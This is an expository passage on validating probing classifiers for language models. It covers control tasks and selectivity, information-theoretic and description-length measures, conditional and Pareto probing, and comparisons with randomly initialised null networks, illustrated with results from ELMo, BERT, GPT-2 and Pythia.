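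Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. Accuracy on real tags hardly changed, while accuracy on random labels fell by 12 points. Ten units seem to be enough to capture the regularities of English word classes but too few to keep thousands of arbitrary labels apart. Training on fewer sentences (4,000 or 400) also raised selectivity for parts of speech. Part of this effect is automatic, because fewer of the test words appear in a smaller training set, which lowers the maximum possible control accuracy even if the probe memorises as well as before.

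Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of selective and unselective probes, training ten of each kind. The network probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "Kan.-based National Pizza". But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the Treebank tags it as singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network probes found "ends like a plural" and "is a proper noun" separately in the vectors and combined them. If they are right, the distinction between singular and plural names came partly from the probe, and crediting ELMo with it would be the same kind of error as labeling a direction "plural" because it responds to "news".

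### Grammatical trees and a reversal between layers

Hewitt and Liang built another control for dependency edges, the task of finding each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The keys rust", the parent of "The" is "keys". Because sentences differ in length, they couldn't give each word type a fixed parent, so they randomly assigned each type one of three rules: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

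The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words with a single matrix of weights. By default it reached 89.0 per cent on real edges and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3 and 93.0, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar. Dropout of 40 per cent raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7. The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default value, but its results table shows that the figure belongs to the dropout setting. The difference matters because people often cite this work for the advice to use simple probes, and without dropout the simple probe was only modestly selective on this task.

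Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the one with two hidden layers was more accurate on real edges (92.8 per cent) than the simpler bilinear one (91.0). They infer that ELMo's vectors contain some information about trees that a bilinear probe can't extract. A researcher who uses only the most selective probe may miss this information.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer's vectors because that layer is closer to the input. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so probes on the first layer may rely on it more. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that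 earlier studies had found that simple and complex probes rank representations in much the same order. Ranking by selectivity, however, can reverse the order.

Hewitt and Liang say that all their probes are more selective on the second layer, for both tasks. But by their own figures, the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependency edges was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Even for parts of speech, it is hard to say which layer represents them better. The second layer may encode them in a more general way, or it may have lost some information about the words, which would lower control accuracy and raise selectivity even if the layer represented grammar no better.

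### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, control accuracy should depend on the probe and not much on which network the vectors come from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this with GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and a copy with randomly reset weights.

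Two of the three probes were the usual linear and neural network classifiers. The third, prompting, puts 200 learned vectors in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech, without a separate classifier.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real / control (%) | Selectivity | Reset GPT-2: real / control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 | 5.5 |
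| Network | 94.0 / 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear | 89.6 / 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 | 3.1 |

Control accuracy fell for every probe when the trained model was reset. The results for prompting are the hardest to reconcile. On the trained model, prompting was the least selective of the three probes, which should mean that it does the most learning of its own. But on the reset model it barely improved on the 12.6 per cent accuracy that comes from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it does the least.

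The objection is correct, but it counts more against one way of reading control accuracy than against selectivity itself. The probe has to store the random labels, but it can look them up only if the vectors let it tell the words apart. Hewitt and Liang already assume this in their explanation of the two ELMo layers. They also probed an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. Control accuracy was higher there than on the trained first layer (75.7 against 71.2 per cent for linear probes), presumably because the words were still easy to tell apart. So whether a random network raises or lowers control accuracy depends on how well it preserves word identity.

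The figures from Li and colleagues show that selectivity can be useful. On the reset model, the network probe got 47.9 per cent of the real tags right, well above guessing, but its selectivity was only 2.2, which correctly indicates that it could have achieved nearly all of this accuracy by memorising. On the trained model, the same probe had a selectivity of 24.4. Selectivity seems reliable enough for checking a particular accuracy score, but much less reliable for ranking different probes or layers.

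### How much a selectivity score can show

A highly selective probe may be detecting a property that only correlates with the target. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in their survey that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose a direction responds to a final "s", and we use it to predict whether nouns are plural. It does well on the real task, because most plurals end in "s", but badly on the control task, because the random labels of "keys", "dogs" and "news" have nothing to do with their endings. The probe is highly selective, although "ends in s" describes the direction better than "plural". The control task rules out only the explanation that the probe memorised a label for each word.

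The size of a selectivity score is also hard to interpret. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report 96 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 63 per cent on the control task for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They describe the resulting selectivity of 33 as in line with probes that the literature accepts. Their probe had two layers of weights, like the one with a selectivity of 4.5 on ELMo, but they used a different model, different text and 17 tags instead of Hewitt and Liang's 45. They also stopped training on the control task after the same number of steps as the real task. If arbitrary labels take longer to learn than grammatical ones, 63 per cent understates how much the probe could memorise. A threshold for "selective enough" would not carry over between two such experiments. Some later methods measure information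 or description length instead of accuracy.

One partial remedy is to repeat the control many times and measure how much the result varies. A five-point gap between the probe and its control means a lot if repeated controls differ by half a point, but very little if they differ by ten. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) does this with random labels and with random directions, and divides the gap by the spread of each control. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages, which plain subtraction would have hidden.

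Selectivity can be negative even when a model's representations contain the information being probed for. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points during training. For two properties, a word's depth in the grammatical tree and its distance from its parent, selectivity was negative at all 19 points but rose steadily, so the models were apparently learning something about both. The control task was easier than the real one because its labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe can identify easily, whereas depth and distance depend on the rest of the sentence.

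### Matching the control to the shortcut

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Giving each word type a random label is a good control for parts of speech because the obvious shortcut is word identity. Other properties may have different shortcuts, which would require different controls. In general, a control task must share with the real task any structure that a probe could exploit without detecting the property being tested.

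A control task can easily break this rule by randomising too much. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If each example gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new examples, however much it memorises. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image generators, uses this kind of control, permuting the labels across examples. Such a control can catch leaks between the training and test data, but subtracting chance from a probe's accuracy does not measure its capacity to memorise.

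The split between training and test data can also stop a control from working. In several of Wang and colleagues' tasks, probes predicted how common a word or short sequence of words is. They gave each sequence a random control value but kept the test sequences out of the training data, so $s$ in the ceiling was zero. The control probes did worse than always guessing the average, which made their scores negative, and subtracting those scores made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

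Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, did without a control task for the same reason. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data, so memorising the counts for whole words would not have helped a probe on the test. But language models split long words into several tokens, and different words can share a token. One of the probes used the vector at the last token. If that token is "ness", the word has at least two s's, and a probe could learn this from other words with the same ending. A control task that gave each final token a random label would have tested for this.

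Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a clear recent example of a well-matched control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They saved the activation vector at each token of a model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes out its intermediate steps before answering a question. Then they ran the model again with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the vector at the prompt's last token with one of the saved vectors. They labelled the saved vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They used linear probes to predict this label from the saved vector, for 25 reasoning tasks and two models.

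Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random recovering vector above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But vectors from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating a vector's position in the chain, without detecting anything about the answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls based on position. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels are no longer matched to the right questions.

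| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes could recover position well enough to learn some arbitrary labels for it. The within-position control is more directly relevant because it measures how well a probe could do from the positions' actual success rates alone, which is barely above chance. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though some of these results were weak. On a set of causal judgement questions, the probe for Qwen scored 0.524, with a within-position selectivity of 0.042 and an origin selectivity slightly below zero.

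A probe could also use question difficulty, rather than position, as a shortcut. More of the vectors in an easy question's chain will recover the answer, so a probe that only detected easy questions would beat the within-position control, which shuffles labels between questions. Shuffling the labels within each chain would test for this, because every question would keep its own success rate.

Other studies have adapted the control to other shortcuts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a property along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control moves the entire run of labels from one sequence to another, so the labels still change realistically along the sequence. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed at about 0.5, which is chance, while the real probes scored 0.9997 or higher. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs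 that a model has trained on a benchmark's questions by comparing its vectors for two sets of questions. Because the sets might also differ in wording or length, the method requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences alone, in addition to random labels.

Subject number needs both kinds of comparison. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia-410M on 29,985 sentences in which one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys next to the counter". The probe received the vector at the last token before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. For the control, they tied random labels to that last token, here "counter". They also measured the accuracy of predicting the verb form that usually follows each last token in the training data. This rule was right 84.7 per cent of the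 time, compared with 66.9 per cent for always guessing "plural". It probably works so well because the last token is often one of the nouns in between, and the sentences were chosen so that these nouns differ in number from the subject.

The probe reached 93 per cent after about 1,000 steps of the model's training, so it did more than look up the last word. But in these sentences "the subject is plural" largely coincides with "a singular noun stands before the verb", so the probe could still have read the number of the intervening noun and reversed it, even for nouns absent from its training data. A probe that relied on this rule would be selective, because random labels don't follow it, and could also beat the lookup. Separating the two properties requires sentences like "The keys next to the counters", where both nouns are plural.

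## Information-theoretic measures of what a probe shows

Researchers use control tasks to penalize probes that can learn a lot on their own. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead that to measure how much information activation vectors contain about a property, we should use the most accurate probe we can find, however complex. But their argument also implies that we can know the answer before training any probe, so the amount of information is probably not what we wanted to know.

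### Why the sentence already contains everything

Suppose the property $T$ is the number of the subject, and singular and plural subjects are equally common. Someone who knows nothing else needs 1 bit on average to specify $T$. This is its entropy, $H(T)$. Someone who knows the activation vectors $R$ needs fewer bits, $H(T \mid R)$. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

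A probe assigns a probability to each label. Its loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and one can split this loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T \mid R) + D.$$

$D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. So $H(T)$ minus the loss is at most $I(T;R)$, and a better probe gives a tighter estimate. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

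The rest follows from the data-processing inequality, which holds that no computation on some data can add information about anything else.

1. The network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
2. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one can compute $S$ from $R$, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$.
3. Therefore $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

If "encodes" means "has mutual information with", every layer of a lossless network encodes whether the subject is singular or plural exactly as well as the printed sentence does. It also encodes whether the sentence has a prime number of letters. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that replacing BERT's representation of each sentence with an arbitrary serial number would lose no mutual information with any property.

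In 2020 the second step rested on a mild assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, the usual kind of language model, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point. With probability 1 over the random initial weights, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and this stays true after any finite number of training steps. The paper also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no pair with the same vector. Given GPT-2 Small's vectors at every position, its algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error.

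They correctly conclude that the information is still present when a probe fails. But this result helps little, because the theorem also covers untrained networks, so preserving information is no sign that a network has learned anything. And in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were only 0.001 apart, a difference that may well have no effect on later layers.

### Control functions

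Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function $c$, which removes something from the vectors and leaves the labels alone. Theirs removes context, by swapping each word's vector for a fixed vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information that this destroys:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

They estimated the gain for parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Probes on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and probes on BERT left 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the entropy. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits.

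The true gain can't be negative, because $c(R)$ contains nothing that isn't in $R$. The negative estimates therefore come from the probes, which learned less from BERT's vectors than from the simpler ones. For dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object", the gain was positive in every language but never exceeded about 12 per cent.

If $R$ is lossless, the gain equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself, so even a perfect estimate would measure a property of English or Turkish rather than of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers work out how to define "ease of extraction" instead.

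### Are the two controls equivalent?

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue that control tasks and control functions have the same error up to irrelevant terms, if we measure both by loss rather than accuracy. Their derivation starts from the two parts of the loss.

1. On the real task, the loss is $H(T) - I(T;R) + D$.
2. On a control task with labels $C$, it is $H(C) - I(C;R) + D_C$. If the labels are independent of the vectors, $I(C;R) = 0$.
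3. The control loss minus the real loss is then $I(T;R) - (D - D_C)$ plus a constant.
4. For a control function, the loss on $c(R)$ minus the loss on $R$ is $G - (D - D_c)$, where $D_c$ is the probe's error on $c(R)$.

Each method's estimate is therefore off by the difference between two error terms, and nobody can compute either term. If both controls are perfectly random, $D_C$ and $D_c$ depend only on how common the labels are and how the experimenter randomised, not on the representation.

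The condition is strong. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, every word keeps its random label, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label. $D_C$ then measures how badly the probe memorises, which is the purpose of the control. If the labels were independent of the vectors, the probe would have nothing to memorise. The control function is also designed to keep the word's identity. The proof of equivalence therefore applies to idealised controls that do little more than subtract a constant.

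The experiments also give little evidence that selectivity and gain agree. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). Belinkov's description of the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice seems too strong.

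The first step of the derivation is more useful than the conclusion. If every layer is lossless, $I(T;R)$ is the same for all of them, so any difference in loss between two layers comes from $D$, how far a particular kind of probe with a particular amount of training falls short. Ease of extraction must therefore be some measure of $D$.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures what a probe shows by the length of a message. Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the message length also has to account for the probe.

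The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

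where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

In this invented example, each of 80 sentences has a singular or plural subject. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Sentences | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 (no probe) | 10.0 | 0.50 (no probe) | 10.0 |
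| 11–20 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 16.0 | | 37.7 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 80 bits. The two probes reach the same final accuracy, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the layers. But sending the labels with layer B takes more than twice as many bits as with the other layer, because layer B's probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

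Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for real parts of speech, then for random labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but encoding the random labels took about 1.7 times as many bits. Across ten probe settings on these vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and code length never did. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently depending on the random seed, while the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart.

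A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits than they save in encoding the labels. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units when the probe predicted real tags from ELMo's first layer, and 272 and 260 when it predicted random labels. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitably small probe by hand.

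Both codes depend on the experimenter's choices. The number of bits needed to encode a weight depends on a prior, a distribution over possible weights that is fixed in advance, and one can choose a prior that makes almost any kind of probe seem to need few bits. The online code has no explicit prior, but the experimenter still has to choose the probe's architecture and how to train it.

The online code measures how quickly a new probe learns to extract a property from the vectors, which may not reflect how easily the network itself can use that property. The network's later layers adapted to the earlier layers throughout training, so they might easily use a format that a new probe takes a long time to learn. Belinkov does cite one encouraging result from Lovering and colleagues, who found that the easier a property was to extract by this measure, the more the model's predictions tended to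 be consistent with it.

Researchers still use the method. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender in language models. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the code length without a probe by the online code length to compare results across datasets of different sizes. In the example above, this ratio is 5.0 for layer A and 2.1 for layer B.

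*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) instead uses bits to put an upper limit on what a small probe could have memorised. If a probe's weights can hold 10,000 bits and there are a million random yes-or-no labels, it can store a hundredth of a bit per label and get at most about 56 per cent of them right. Much higher accuracy would rule out pure memorisation, because it would mean that the labels aren't random relative to the vectors. But grammatical labels follow rules, and a rule may take very few bits to store.

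### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) redefine information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In their example, intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but the messages are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. $H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach given $R$, and $H_\mathcal{V}(T)$ is the lowest loss without it. The usable information is

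$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information.

Suppose a layer has two entries, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the subject is plural exactly when they differ. The mutual information between the layer and the subject's number is 1 bit. But neither entry alone carries any information about number, and the best linear probe assigns plural a probability of 50 per cent on every input, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer multiplies the two entries together, the product is −1 for plurals and 1 for singulars. A linear probe can read number from this product, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

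Usable information seems much closer to what people mean when they say that a layer "represents" number. It also makes explicit what is assumed about the layer's reader. Linear probes assume that whatever reads the layer takes weighted sums. Unlike description length, usable information does not depend on how many examples a probe needs, because it is defined by the best probe in the family, not the one that training finds first.

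### Conditional probing

Most studies compare a layer with a baseline by probing each separately and subtracting the scores. Suppose a layer kept only what context decides, such as whether "watch" is a noun or a verb, and discarded everything the word alone determines. Few words are ambiguous, so the layer would score worse than plain word vectors, even though it contains the information they lack.

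To avoid this, Hewitt and colleagues give the probe the baseline $B$ together with the layer. One probe gets both, a second gets $B$ and a row of zeros, and the difference between them estimates

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B, R).$$

This can matter a lot for a linear probe, but it would make no difference for one with unlimited computational power, because a lossless layer already contains all the information in the baseline.

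It was unclear in the previous section whether ELMo's second layer represents parts of speech worse than the first or only retains less information about the word's identity. The first and second layers add 0.20 and 0.16 bits to the word vectors under separate probing, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits under conditional probing. About half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already had. Conditional probing also showed that part-of-speech information from context lasts into much deeper layers of RoBERTa than separate probing had suggested. It did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

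*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends this by letting the researcher choose any baseline that suits the scientific question, not only a layer of the model, and by comparing the result with a ceiling, which is how well the property could be predicted from the full input. Choosing the baseline would help with Wang and colleagues' agreement sentences, where the subject's number can be inferred from the number of the last noun before the verb. With that noun's number as the baseline, no layer can add information about the subject's number, so the result would correctly be zero for any model.

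### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity, instead of choosing one probe or one level of complexity. A probe is on the frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier (its "hypervolume") summarises how well a representation does across all levels of complexity. For example, if the complexity scale ends at 1, and the best probe's accuracy is 0.5 from complexity 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.9 from 0.6 to 1, the area is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56.

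They show that preferring simple probes can lead to absurd results. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes identified parts of speech more accurately from fixed word vectors than from BERT at every level of probe complexity, even when each vector was an arbitrary code for the word. This is partly because the task is too easy. In English, looking up each word in a dictionary made from the training data gives 86 per cent accuracy.

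So they moved to a harder task, recovering the whole grammatical tree. In English the area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, and BERT's area was also larger in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They take this to show that context-dependent vectors contain much more information about syntax, although in Marathi BERT's area was slightly smaller (0.25 against 0.27).

The plot still requires a definition of complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, a measure of its overall size. For neural networks, they used accuracy on training data with shuffled labels, which measures how much the probe can memorise. These don't measure the same thing, and they call the evaluation of complexity "a very open problem". The network's own components presumably fall somewhere on the horizontal axis, but the curve doesn't show where.

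### Which probe reads like the network?

Comparing the losses of different families can't settle which one to use, because adding probes to a family never raises its lowest possible loss. The largest family therefore always does at least as well as the others, but using it amounts to measuring mutual information, which is the same for every lossless layer. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, and deliberately don't say which family is correct. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue that the choice should depend on the goal of the research. Someone who wants a reliable monitor can reasonably use a more flexible probe than someone who wants to know what information the next layer can use.

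Researchers mostly use linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself. In its preliminary tests, nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which model was better and how accuracy changed from layer to layer. This supports using linear probes for those comparisons, but a linear probe's failure still doesn't show that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues cite a nonlinear probe that recovered syntax better than comparable linear ones in several languages. Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes where possible, considering description length, and being careful when only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

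Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation. This seems the best rule for anyone interested in the network itself. By this rule, a linear probe is right for the last layer, where a linear map produces the scores for the next word. For grammatical trees, they built a probe in the form of an attention head, since attention is the only part of a transformer that has access to several words at once.

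Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. Their attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. A more restricted probe, like those used in earlier studies, extracted only 23, so those studies had probably underestimated how much attention could extract. But this approach gives a different family of probes for each component, and it measures only what a component could extract with freshly trained weights. When Pimentel and colleagues used the existing weights of BERT's heads, none of the heads produced attention patterns that looked much like trees. Each head may handle only part of the tree, or the heads may not use the trees at all.

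## Comparison with random networks and random features

Researchers can also test an analysis by running the whole of it on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, such as a copy of the network with random weights, and checking whether it still produces an explanation. Such a system is called a null model, or null. This test changes the network, whereas a control task changes the labels and an information measure changes how the probe is scored. If a probe finds grammatical number just as easily in an untrained network, its success on the trained network isn't evidence that training produced a representation of number.

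### Sentiment in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT with random weights. It gives the network 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages the activation vectors over each sentence. At each layer, it takes the directions along which these averages vary most and correlates each one with whether the sentence is positive or negative. Some of the correlations have a p-value below 0.05, and a simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance.

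Chance could explain the correlations. If we test 20 directions in each of 12 layers, and none has anything to do with sentiment, about 12 of the 240 will still have p-values below 0.05. The paper deliberately leaves out a correction for multiple comparisons and says the correlations probably wouldn't survive one. The probe's success is probably not due to chance. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews, so a probe can learn to predict sentiment from those vectors. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

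The paper distinguishes four ways for an analysis to fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or it passes only because nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly, as when someone looks for a single direction and the network uses a circle.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
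- Mismatch between measurement and claim: someone measures whether a property is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT shows estimation error in the correlations and a mismatch in the probe. Ordinary statistics can handle the estimation error, and null models can handle much of the mismatch. Neither helps to choose between the labels "plural" and "plural or looks plural" when both fit the same activations.

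### Choosing a null model

Each null keeps some properties of the original system and destroys others, so each tests something different. In the table, "embeddings" are the vectors that the network looks up for each token before its first layer, and a "block" is one of the layers that follow.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the result depend on training at all? |
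| All blocks random, trained embeddings | Embeddings | Do the blocks add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block re-initialised | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | Lengths and angles of the activation vectors | Does it depend on particular neurons, or on the format that later layers expect? |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | Could the method do this well with labels unrelated to the text? |
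| Early checkpoint | Part of the training | Did the result appear before or after this point in training? |

A poorly chosen null can be impossible or far too easy to beat. Rotation, for example, is useless for testing a linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated vectors can do exactly as well as one trained on the originals. With activation $h = (3, 1)$ and probe direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection is 2.6. A quarter turn changes them to $(-1, 3)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the projection is still 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. Rotation is better suited to testing claims about single neurons.

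Shuffled labels can be too weak a baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that approximate solutions to physics equations, and these solutions are mostly smooth functions of position and time. Shuffling a concept's values across positions destroys the smoothness, so every concept scored well above its shuffled version. But a random network also computes many smooth functions, so *PhysSAE* uses five untrained networks and a larger number of networks trained on other equations as its nulls. Each null network gets its own SAE and probes, and a result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the null scores. The networks trained on other equations help to separate what training on the studied equation produced from what any training would produce.

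*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT's vectors with random vectors of the same size and variance, which are an even easier baseline to beat. The random vectors contain no information about the text, so beating them shows only that BERT's vectors contain some. A random network is harder to beat because its outputs retain information about the input words.

A null can also control for a suspected shortcut. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia-160M through 32 checkpoints and probes for categories of words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Its null categories are sets of random tokens that resemble the real categories in their mix of frequency, length, vector size and spelling. A probe that only detected short, common words should do as well on the null categories as on the real ones.

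A poorly matched random comparison can reverse a result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two defensible searches for a circuit (the set of connections responsible for a behaviour) lead to different claims. Over circuits of all sizes, the claims differed for 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 68 per cent for random sets of connections, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable than random ones. But a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the model, and so always leads to the same claim. For circuits of equal size, the claims differed for 27 per cent of discovered pairs and 42 per cent of random pairs, so the discovered circuits were more stable.

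### The randomisation test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test that works with any method that produces a score.

1. Choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the whole method on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Draw $B$ null models and run the whole method on each, including the training of a new probe, to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
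4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were another draw from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 null models it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If one null model does as well, $p$ is 2/21, or about 0.095.

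The paper concludes that a small number of null models, $B$, is enough, which is true for a single test. But someone who tests 12 layers and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm could divide the threshold by 12, and would then need at least 239 null models. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the null randomises all the weights is also a little too strong, because a test at the 5 per cent level lets through up to one in twenty of them.

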